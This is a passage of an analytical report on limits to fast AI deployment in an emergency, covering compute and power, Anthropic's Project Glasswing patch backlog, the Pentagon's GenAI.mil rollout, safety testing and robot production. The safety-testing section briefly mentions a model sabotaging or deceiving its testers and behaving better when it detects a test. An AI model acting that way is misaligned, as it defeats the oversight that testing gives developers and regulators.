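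Other measures look much worse. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research* reports that 1,200 trials had been suspended by July 2020. *Global Association of the COVID-19 Pandemic With Pediatric Clinical Trial Publication* found that clinical trial publications fell by 12.9 percent in 2022, and pediatric trial publications by 35.8 percent. It also cites a 69 percent drop in new trials for other diseases in the United States. This drop is so far from Agarwal's full-year worldwide figure that the two probably cover different periods as well as different places.

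Much of this harm came from the pandemic itself rather than the vaccine program, because hospitals closed research units and moved staff to sick patients, and some patients were afraid to visit clinics. Crash research alone therefore probably diverted little other work during Covid-19. It probably diverted more in the Second World War, when most of the country's leading physicists and chemists worked on military problems. Counts of new trials also miss those that started and then stalled, which may explain why publications were still falling two years later.

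Some of the waste happened inside the emergency effort. Gross and Sampat point to the large number of trials of one drug, hydroxychloroquine, and find no American body in 2020 that looked for gaps and duplication as the wartime medical committee had. Trials competed for a limited number of sick patients, so each redundant trial could slow the testing of a better treatment.

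## Computing capacity and electric power as limits on fast AI deployment

A trained AI model is a computer file, so copies don't have to be manufactured the way vaccines, ships and shells did after engineers had finished designing them. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that developers adjust during training, takes up about a terabyte at one byte each. A connection that carries 100 gigabits a second can copy it in about 80 seconds. For the model itself, the lag between invention and mass deployment therefore includes no time for building plants, tooling them or increasing production.

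Each running copy of an AI model still needs chips, a building and electricity. Developers use compute (computing hardware and running time) first to train a model and then for inference, which means running it to do work. Every AI capability needs inference compute, and in the first weeks of a crisis a government could use only the chips that companies had already installed.

### How many copies could run at once

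Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, counts AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 40 million H100-equivalents should be running at the end of 2026.

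Electricity use gives a similar figure. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers, whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts (GW). The five largest sites need about 0.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 99 sites hold roughly 17 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a slightly smaller set of sites held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, which implies a world total a little under 40 million.

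The number of chips that one busy copy needs is much less certain. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported figures for its own service that imply about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per chip per second. At 50 tokens a second for each copy, one chip could serve 20 copies. The example below assumes a model that needs 20 times as much computing per token, so each copy uses one H100-equivalent. It also assumes that 70 percent of the chips are working at any moment, because data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their maximum power.

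An AI copy can work 168 hours a week, while a full-time worker works about 40. If a copy gets as much done in an hour as a person, it does the work of 4.2 people. The American share in the table, 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022, comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Chips used | H100-equivalents | Copies at once | Worker-hours a week | Full-time workers |
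|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the world | 40 million | 28 million | 4.7 billion | 118 million |
| All in the United States | 29 million | 20 million | 3.4 billion | 85 million |
| Half of those in the United States | 14 million | 10 million | 1.7 billion | 42 million |

If each copy needed ten chips, half of the American capacity would do the work of about 4 million people, which is still more than the civilian workforce of the US government. If each needed a tenth of a chip, it would do the work of over 400 million. The assumption that a copy does as much in an hour as a person is at least as uncertain as the number of chips per copy, since it holds for some tasks and is badly wrong for others.

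Capacity is also growing faster than the number of chips. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. An emergency program would speed up deployment only if it increased capacity faster than this.

### Taking over existing data centers

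Data centers are easier to convert than the plants in any of the earlier programs. A car factory needed new tooling before it could make tanks, whereas a data center can switch to a different model once engineers have loaded the file. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to rent all of its rival xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Google and Amazon use chips of their own design, however, and engineers would need extra time to make a model run well on a type of chip it hasn't run on before.

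A government would have few owners to deal with. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Half of the American chips would be about 36 percent of the world's. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent at the end of 2025, so a government that wanted this much would also have to take chips from other users, including social media recommendation systems, businesses that rent computing power, and smaller AI developers. Stopping training first would probably be the least painful, since customers would not notice for months, though it would delay the next model.

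There is little idle computing capacity to absorb a surge in demand, so the situation resembles American factories in 1943 more than in 1939. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

### The waits for new capacity

A government that needed more computing capacity than existing data centers could provide would have to wait for several kinds of equipment. Some figures in the table are at least a year old, and those for packaging, memory and chip plants are single examples.

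| Step | Time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Installing delivered servers | Weeks | The cloud company CoreWeave, late 2025 |
| Data center in an existing building | 4 months at the fastest | xAI's Colossus 1, 2024 |
| New data center | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | Large sites that Epoch AI tracks |
| More advanced packaging | About 1.5 years | Forecast by the chipmaker TSMC, 2023 |
| More memory | About 2 years | A South Korean plant by SK hynix, begun in 2024 |
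| Transformers | 2.5 years on average, 2.8 for the largest | Survey of orders, 2026 |
| Large gas turbines | About 3 years without a reservation | GE Vernova's order book, late 2025 |
| Connection to the grid | Up to 7 years | Northern Virginia, 2024 |
| New chip plant | About 3.5 years | TSMC's first plant in Arizona, 2021 to 2024 |

Server installation times have fallen quickly. CoreWeave's fell from about three months in the spring of 2025 to weeks by the end of that year. But buyers also have to get the chips, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). A government could use a priority order to get chips first, which would delay deliveries to other buyers.

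The fastest known data center construction project reused an old building. Suppliers told xAI that its first Colossus site would take 24 months, but the company finished it in 122 days inside a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, according to Bond's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by an investment firm. The site used mobile gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power at first. Pfizer also saved time by reusing a building in 1943, when it made penicillin in an old ice factory. Building on empty land takes much longer. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives the range in the table, and the largest sites have started operating in under two years.

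Those times apply only to projects that are built. The research firm Sightline Climate, cited by the construction software company Archdesk, counted about 16 GW of data centers due in 2026 but only 5 GW under construction. About a quarter of the capacity expected in 2025 had been delayed.

A large data center cannot take power from the grid without transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that transformers now arrive an average of 128 weeks after the order, and the largest take 144 weeks. The building takes about two years, so if a developer orders both on the same day, the building is finished before the transformer arrives. Developers have responded by ordering early, which is at-risk production paid for by private companies. Chevron, for example, ordered seven large gas turbines about two years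 before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft.

AI chip production depends on advanced packaging, which joins processors and fast memory into one unit. A shortage of either packaging or memory limits how many chips can be finished. In 2023 TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, expected to need about a year and a half to catch up with demand for packaging, but demand then grew more than it had forecast.

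### The limit at three months, one year and three years

At three months, the number of chips already running limits deployment. Under the same growth assumption as before, buyers probably own another 10 million H100-equivalents that are in transit or awaiting installation. Putting all of them to work would increase running capacity by about a quarter.

Over one year, the limit is probably the supply of buildings with power. Including cooling and other equipment, each H100-equivalent needs about 1.2 kilowatts, so another 10 million would need 12 gigawatts, slightly more than New York City's peak demand. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked powered buildings. Chips are scarce too, and a government could be short of both, but it could at least send the chips to sites with power.

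The United States has enough electricity overall for its AI data centers, but getting power to a particular place and at the hours of highest demand is difficult. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, American AI data centers will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, and 30 GW is about 5 percent of US generating capacity, compared with about 90 percent of Britain's. The Department of Energy estimates that more than 35 GW of American backup generation goes unused, and in May 2026 it ordered such generators to run for three days during a heat wave, according to Certrec's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026). Running them for a few hours a day could free grid power for data centers, though many would be unsuitable for continuous use.

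Three years into a mobilization, the limit on AI deployment depends on how soon the government ordered transformers and turbines. If it ordered them on the first day, most will have arrived, and the limit will be the output of chip plants that companies had started building before the mobilization, because a plant begun that day would not yet be producing. If it waited a year, electric power will still be the limit.

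### Emergency measures in 2026

On April 20, 2026, President Trump issued five determinations under the Defense Production Act, covering grid equipment, large-scale energy infrastructure, natural gas, coal and petroleum. In the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), he found that the country's capacity to make and install transformers, high-voltage lines and similar equipment was "dangerously limited". The determination waives several of the act's usual conditions and lets the Department of Energy use the act's financing powers for this equipment.

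These determinations do not require companies to do anything, as Mondaq's *Defense Production Act determinations could reshape domestic energy and infrastructure strategy* points out, so their effect depends on funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* found no clear source of funding in the spring. Congress had appropriated $1 billion for work under the act, but some of it may already have gone elsewhere. The Pentagon has asked for $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, nearly 100 times the previous amount. President Biden issued a similar determination on transformers and other grid parts in June 2022, but in 2024 buyers were still waiting more than two years for delivery.

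The first projects are small. In October the Department of Energy offered up to $50 million to a project in Virginia and West Virginia (*Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project*, 2026). Utilities there will put better wires on existing power lines and use sensors to work out how much current each line can safely carry. This should add 290 megawatts of capacity, which is enough for about 240,000 H100-equivalents and is a fifth of the power that the largest data center's computing equipment draws. The department expects the project to add this capacity one to four years sooner than an ordinary upgrade would, but it will still take 48 months.

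Ordinary grants have so far been larger. In September the department awarded $1.9 billion to transmission projects that it expects to add 23 GW to the grid in "record time" (Howland, 2026, *Advanced transmission projects get $1.9B in DOE funding*). Since October it has also offered $237 million to refurbish old grid equipment and replace imported materials and parts.

The emergency the president declared on August 26 may slow construction. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) lets the energy secretary block foreign equipment from suppliers with ties to certain countries if the equipment could allow sabotage or remote access. He can also order owners to replace equipment already in use. The order covers transformers, turbines, batteries and backup generators, and provides no money for making substitutes. The secretary has until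 December 24 to publish the rules. Until then, data center developers face considerable uncertainty about what they can buy, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It is also unclear whether the order covers the power systems inside data centers, according to Latitude Media's *Three questions left open by Trump's bulk power executive order*.

Some states and towns are resisting new data centers. Less than three months after the April determinations, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind. She wanted to keep residents from paying for power lines built for customers who might never arrive. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI plans to have a data center, has banned any others.

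Hochul's worry has some basis. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) describes the cost dispute in PJM, the power market that serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available, based on forecasts of demand. Its independent monitor calculated that data centers added $6.5 billion to the $16.4 billion cost of one auction, and that $6.2 billion of this came from data centers that were only forecast. Developers sometimes ask several utilities to connect the same project, which inflates the forecasts. Federal regulators oversee the wholesale market and states oversee most household rates, so no single authority can decide who pays if the demand never appears.

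A war would worsen this conflict. The PJM region has 31 percent of US steel capacity and 55 percent of US titanium capacity, so arms makers there would need more power at the same time as the data centers.

### Whether money and authority can shorten the waits

One reason for optimism is that suppliers' estimates have often proved too long. xAI finished a project in a sixth of the time it was quoted, and CoreWeave cut its installation time from months to weeks. The largest data center's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Governments also have tools that companies lack. They can take equipment ordered for other uses and promise to buy a factory's output for years.

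The main reason to doubt that emergency mobilization would speed up AI deployment is that money is already plentiful. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3 percent of US national output. Transformers cost four to six times what they did before 2022 (Derentz, Willey and Bazilian, 2026, *What the US executive order on bulk-power systems gets right*), yet utilities still wait years for them. Imports have historically supplied about 80 percent of large transformers, and only one American company makes the special steel for their cores. In the wartime programs, by contrast, government money often paid for factories that nobody else would have built.

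How much emergency mobilization could speed up transformer production depends on why manufacturers have not expanded faster. American toolmakers held back in 1940 because they feared that orders would vanish. If transformer makers have the same fear, a government promise to buy would help where high prices have not. If they lack core steel and skilled workers, the promise would help only after someone had built the steel plants and trained the workers. The United States has only one domestic supplier of core steel, which suggests that materials are at least part of the problem.

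In the 1940s, new American factories for known products took 18 to 26 months to reach volume production. If a transformer factory took as long, it would reach full output only a few months before the delivery of a transformer ordered normally on the day the factory project began. So emergency powers could probably bring electricity to a few chosen sites a year or more sooner, by moving them ahead of other customers, but would add little to the national supply for about two years.

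Money might overcome the political obstacles faster. If the federal government agreed to pay for any power lines that data centers never used, it would remove Hochul's main objection. The Defense Plant Corporation took on a similar risk when it paid for weapons plants before the United States entered World War II.

The corporation also ordered machine tools for a common pool before contractors needed them. A stock of large transformers could similarly save a data center up to two and a half years. Manufacturers build many large transformers to individual customers' specifications, so the government would first have to persuade utilities and developers to accept a few standard designs.

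## Testing, approval and uptake as limits on fast AI deployment

A government with enough chips and electricity can run an AI model, but people still have to test it, approve it and change how they work before it is of much use. Two efforts in 2026 give some idea of how long this takes when leaders are in a hurry. Anthropic gave selected organizations a model that finds security flaws in software, and the US Defense Department gave its three million staff access to commercial AI tools.

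### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it judged that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It expected other developers to have similar models soon, so the partners had to fix their flaws before attackers could use such models to find them. The project was as urgent as a crash program, though a private company ran it.

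The partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 as serious. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

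People must do most of the work between finding a flaw and removing it. A security researcher reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. A maintainer then designs and releases a patch, and users have to install it.

The table covers open-source flaws of all severities. The May figures, except the count of possible flaws, come from Openwall (2026), a security mailing list that copied them from Anthropic's public dashboard. The November figures come directly from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

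| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week between the two dates, and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports still open in November. Some of those reports are mistaken, though, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement.

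In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. By November, the 90 days had passed for the early reports, so this explanation no longer applied to them. Even if each of the 629 patches had fixed a flaw reported by May 22, fewer than 40 percent of those flaws would have been patched after five months.

### Reading the November figures

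Critics and defenders of Glasswing draw different conclusions from the same dashboard. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, makes the critical case. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity found that only 217 of the 37,966 findings, or 0.6 percent, were marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the public register behind the dashboard. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. The ledger also had 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Attackers had used two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Garrity could credit to Anthropic.

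In *Glasswing*, an article for a German AI news site, Cornelißen (2026) checked these numbers and found them correct but incomplete. The 217 are part of the 629 patched flaws, but Anthropic's ledger lists them under a separate status. The ledger shows details as each flaw's disclosure period ends, which may be why the 217 figure lags. Dividing fixes by all 37,966 findings makes repair look worse than it was, because maintainers did not know about most of them. No public count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products.

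Garrity's other main objection is to Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings were real. The figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had checked, about a sixth of the total. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it counts as real both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. The firms checked the most serious findings first, so the rate is weak evidence about the rest.

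Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggest that the unreviewed findings are much weaker. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Curl is old and researchers have checked it heavily, so it probably has fewer real flaws left than most programs.

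Garrity is right that repair is far behind discovery in open-source software, whichever count of fixes one uses. His evidence that the findings were unimportant is weaker. Attackers used only two of the flaws, which would fit equally well if the project had found flaws before attackers did, as intended, or if attackers would never have bothered with most of them.

### Why companies fixed their own code faster

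Companies working on their own software had far better results. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than the ledger's total of 217 after seven months. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that finds flaws and proposes fixes, business customers used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 700 a week, or about 30 times the open-source rate, but the figure combines fixes from many companies, and Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were.

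A company that finds a flaw in its own code can assign a paid engineer who knows the program to fix it, and it doesn't have to write a report for strangers or negotiate a publication date. Open-source maintainers often do this work in their spare time, according to *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source projects. They were also receiving many convincing but false reports that other people had produced with AI, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

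Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That estimate is too low, because in May it could only have covered flaws that maintainers had already patched, and most were still unpatched.

Anthropic was short of people too. In October it wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings. The service lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. By November, 63 percent of the reports had gone to maintainers without an outside check. This saved Anthropic time by moving the checking to maintainers, who were already overloaded.

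More money should help, since a sponsor can pay researchers to check reports and maintainers to work full time. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026), four months after the launch. In the terms used for the wartime programs, Anthropic scaled up production of findings before anyone had paid for the complementary input, the people to act on them.

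### AI tools for the Pentagon's staff

On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where troops, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models for unclassified work. At first it offered only Google's Gemini. In a memo a month later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to make new models available within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). He listed security approvals, testing and contracting among the "blockers" to remove, and he set up a board that could waive any requirement not written into law.

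The first new tools took much longer than 30 days.

| Tool | Start | Available on GenAI.mil | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Announced February 9, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | 203 days |
| Grok | Agreement around December 2025 | August 31, 2026 | About eight months |
| Claude | Planned in December 2025 | Not by the end of August 2026 | – |

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) gives the start date for ChatGPT. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI official still expected it to be ready in early July. Engineers had to build a version separate from the commercial one, find computing capacity for it and track what each user was allowed to see. While one defense agency built this environment, the National Security Agency looked for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. When the tool finally opened, it ran a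 version that OpenAI had already replaced, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

Hegseth's 30 days may be realistic for updating a model that the department already uses, since the environment is already in place. The first approval of each company's product takes longer, but staff could do much of that work before an emergency.

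Claude was absent because of a contract dispute, not testing. Anthropic wanted terms barring Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to stop using its products. In August a federal judge ruled that this was illegal. A government in a crisis could probably settle such a dispute faster, by giving way or by compelling the company, but the Pentagon spent months without a tool it had planned to have.

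GenAI.mil gained users quickly, but only a minority of staff used it nearly every day. It had 1.1 million users after two months, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026). In September a senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of the three million staff had used it, and that about 500,000, or one in six staff, used it nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026). He said about 80,000 had been using generative AI when the administration took office.

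Another official's figure conflicts with these. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* a weekly count larger than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the site. The officials may have counted different groups. Hegseth's memo also ties future funding largely to measures of use and effect, which gives offices a reason to report high numbers.

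Reaching more than a million users within two months of opening is very fast for a large institution. But staff mostly use the models for paperwork such as travel forms, summaries and drafts, and officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use these models in combat. None of the published figures measure whether staff get more done. The compute shortage that worried the Pentagon's chief AI officer in September may also be limiting use.

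### Which safety tests can overlap with use

Safety testing does for an AI model roughly what clinical trials do for a vaccine. Developers and outside testers look for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, then decide who may use the model and with what safeguards. Some of these stages can overlap, as they did in the Covid-19 vaccine trials.

| What testers check | Can it overlap with use? | Reason |
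|---|---|---|
| Everyday mistakes | Yes | Users notice many of them and can usually correct them |
| Security of the system around the model | Partly | Testers can attack it while engineers build it, but secret data has to wait |
| Rare failures | Partly | Early tests limit how common they can be, and monitoring can find more |
| Help with weapons or computer break-ins | Not with public release | Nobody can recall a model file once others have copied it |
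| Sabotage or deception by the model | Not with its use in AI research | It could weaken the tests or influence the next model |

Anthropic's handling of Mythos resembles a trial that enrolls progressively larger groups of volunteers. The company first gave access to about 50 partners and later sold it through its security tool. In October it reorganized access into three tiers, according to Todd (2026) in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The partners had months of use of a model that the company considered too dangerous to release to everyone.

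The longest waits in a vaccine trial are for infections, which vaccine makers cannot speed up as much as AI developers can speed up tests on a computer. If a model does something harmful in a share p of its tasks, the chance that n test runs will catch it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for parallel designs. A 95 percent chance requires n to be about 3/p, so catching a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks takes about 300,000 runs. If each run lasts ten minutes, a thousand copies of the model can finish them in 50 hours.

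People then have to read the results. If an automatic filter flags 1 percent of the runs and each flagged run takes ten minutes to judge, the reading takes 500 hours, or about 12 weeks for one person. A team could finish sooner, but Glasswing's shortage of reviewers makes it doubtful that enough people have the right skills.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested, and testers cannot write a test for a danger nobody has thought of. More test runs do not fix either problem. Those failures may appear only when many people use the model for real work. At ten million tasks a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would happen 100 times a day.

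### What a race tempts developers to skip

Developers who fear falling behind have a reason to shorten tests for harms that are rare, delayed or borne by people other than their customers. Customers quickly notice when a model gives bad answers, so its developer loses business to competitors, but nobody outside the company can easily see that testers had one week instead of ten.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess its newest models, down from months in the past. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which may be partly true because such tests are easy to run in parallel. That same month, the company revised its safety rules so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Developers with such rules could all end up loosening their requirements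 to match those of the least careful developer.

Governments feel the same pressure. Hegseth wrote in his memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that he would rather accept a model that might not reliably do what its users intend than a late one. He has called barriers such as testing "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Meanwhile, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), citing a GAO review, reports that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Filling the other seven would not have slowed deployment. Officials in the wartime programs also accepted risks to save time, but they usually hedged against failure, for example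 with a second bomb design.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require a developer with a much stronger model to wait a fixed period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The legislation would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside developers' offices, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

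The proposed wait is about as long as the two months of safety follow-up that US regulators required for Covid-19 vaccines, but customers could presumably go on using the model in the meantime. The time researchers lose depends on how much faster the new model would make their work. Suppose the wait is 75 days and they carry on with the old model. If the new one would have made them 30 percent faster, they lose about 17 days. If it would have made them three times as fast, they lose 50. The rule therefore delays research most when AI contributes a lot to AI research, which is also when a hidden fault in the model could do the most damage.

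A waiting period achieves little unless testers have access and enough staff to use it. It also binds only developers subject to the law, so in the second example a foreign competitor could gain up to 50 days on them per generation. Whether that matters depends on the size of the lead.

### Whether institutions can adopt AI faster

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who work on AI policy, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades, however fast its abilities improve. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building products, and both from the slower changes in habits, jobs, rules and organizations that make products useful. American factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors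 are dangerous, and think it should be slow there. They also cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI in 2024, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

Critics of the view that institutions adopt technology slowly can reasonably point to emergencies. In February 2020, about 0.1 percent of primary care visits under Medicare, the US health program for older people, took place by telephone or video. In April, the share was over 40 percent. Doctors and patients already had the equipment, and officials relaxed the rules on payment and privacy within weeks. Some institutional delay comes from rules that someone can suspend, or from habits that people drop when the alternative is worse. But video visits left doctors' work much as it was, while radar required new jobs and a new chain of command, and the RAF spent two years on trials even with war approaching.

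Another reply is that AI agents can do the integration themselves by writing the software that connects a model to old systems, moving the data and teaching the staff. Pentagon staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April, but that count doesn't show how many are useful. The speed of Claude Security's customers is better evidence, because they used a model both to find flaws and to write fixes.

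Glasswing is evidence against the view that agents remove the delay. AI is strongest in software, and open-source code involves no factories or patients, but repair still fell far behind because maintainers had to decide whether to trust each report and accept each change. Anthropic could have let its models write thousands of patches, but maintainers would then have had to check them. An agent can do the maintainer's labor, but it can replace the maintainer's judgment only if somebody accepts responsibility for the result.

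Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends that companies install patches automatically wherever they can tolerate the risk of an outage, because manual approval adds delay and delay has become the main danger. Automatic updates can cause outages, as in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty one that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Releasing it to a few machines first would have caught the fault and delayed the update by some hours.

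Narayanan and Kapoor's position is strongest where deployment has to wait for real-world results. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, makes a related argument in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He expects AI to speed up ideas and engineering enormously, leaving militaries to wait for test ranges and field reports. An emergency can suspend an approval rule and agents can supply labor, but a commander still has to see how a new tool performs with real units before relying on it. That could take days for a tool that sorts supply requests. It could take many months for one that chooses targets, unless the commander decides to learn during the fighting, as the RAF's night-fighter crews did in the winter of 1940.

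## Robots and other machines that AI would need

Some AI capabilities are useful as soon as a model runs on a computer, but others also need robots or other machines. Even if a model could control a robot well enough to do most manual work, it would do little of that work until factories had made millions of robots.

Most estimates of how long this would take concern humanoid robots, which have arms and legs and can work in places designed for people. Manufacturers worldwide made about 16,000 of them in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI. Most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, so people buy them mainly for research or publicity.

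Humanoid robot output is rising quickly, but counts differ widely. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports two worldwide estimates, 19,100 and more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's count of more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites the head of an industry body, who put China's total above 40,000. Annual output is therefore probably between 40,000 and 80,000.

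### A billion robots a year from car factories

The writer Benjamin Todd estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that converted car factories could reach an output of about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each weigh 135 billion kilograms. If the converted factories produced half that weight in humanoids of about 80 kilograms each, they would make about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion.

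Todd assumes that the robots can substitute for human workers, so that demand is almost unlimited. He also assumes that car plants can switch to making robots, as they switched to military production in the Second World War. He calculates that without the car plants, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year.

Cost probably would not stop this growth. Todd expects a thousandfold rise in production to cut the price of a robot from $100,000 to about $10,000, because cost falls by about 20 percent each time production doubles. Experience alone cut worker-hours in American war production by only about 14 percent per doubling. At that rate the price would fall to about $22,000. That is less than a dollar an hour if the robot works around the clock for three years.

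The weak step in Todd's estimate is measuring a factory by the weight of what it makes, because a robot has far more precise joints than a car of the same weight would. Denain and Rivière estimate that a car plant makes about 0.1 cars a year per square foot of floor, and that a humanoid plant would make about 0.09 robots. On those figures, the world's car plants have about 900 million square feet and could make about 80 million robots a year. The robot figure is one small plant's target, discounted, so it could easily be wrong, but it would have to be more than ten times too low to support a billion a year.

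A reader replied to Todd that final assembly rarely limits a factory's output. Car plants depend on several layers of suppliers around them, and robots need high-precision parts and long calibration. The reader thought the change would take 20 years. Todd himself wrote that a single part, such as a sensor, might be scarce, and that the growth could take much longer than five years.

The history of wartime conversion also gives less support than Todd suggests. American carmakers switched quickly to trucks and jeeps but needed mostly new plants to build tanks. Going from about 50,000 robots a year to a billion would be a 20,000-fold rise, or about sevenfold every year for five years. American tank output rose 89-fold between 1940 and 1943, with almost all of that growth in the first two years. Penicillin output grew even faster, more than 300-fold from 1943 to 1945, but it started from almost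 nothing, and researchers had greatly improved the mold and the fermentation tanks.

Todd guesses that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, could make the scale-up two to ten times as fast as any in history. That would make his estimate more plausible, but nobody has evidence on how much a superintelligence could speed up a factory.

### How demand shocks change growth

Denain and Rivière start from production records instead of car plants. They compare a product's yearly output growth before and after a sudden jump in demand. A multiplier of 2 means output doubled in a year. The last column divides the multiplier after the jump by the one before it.

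| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
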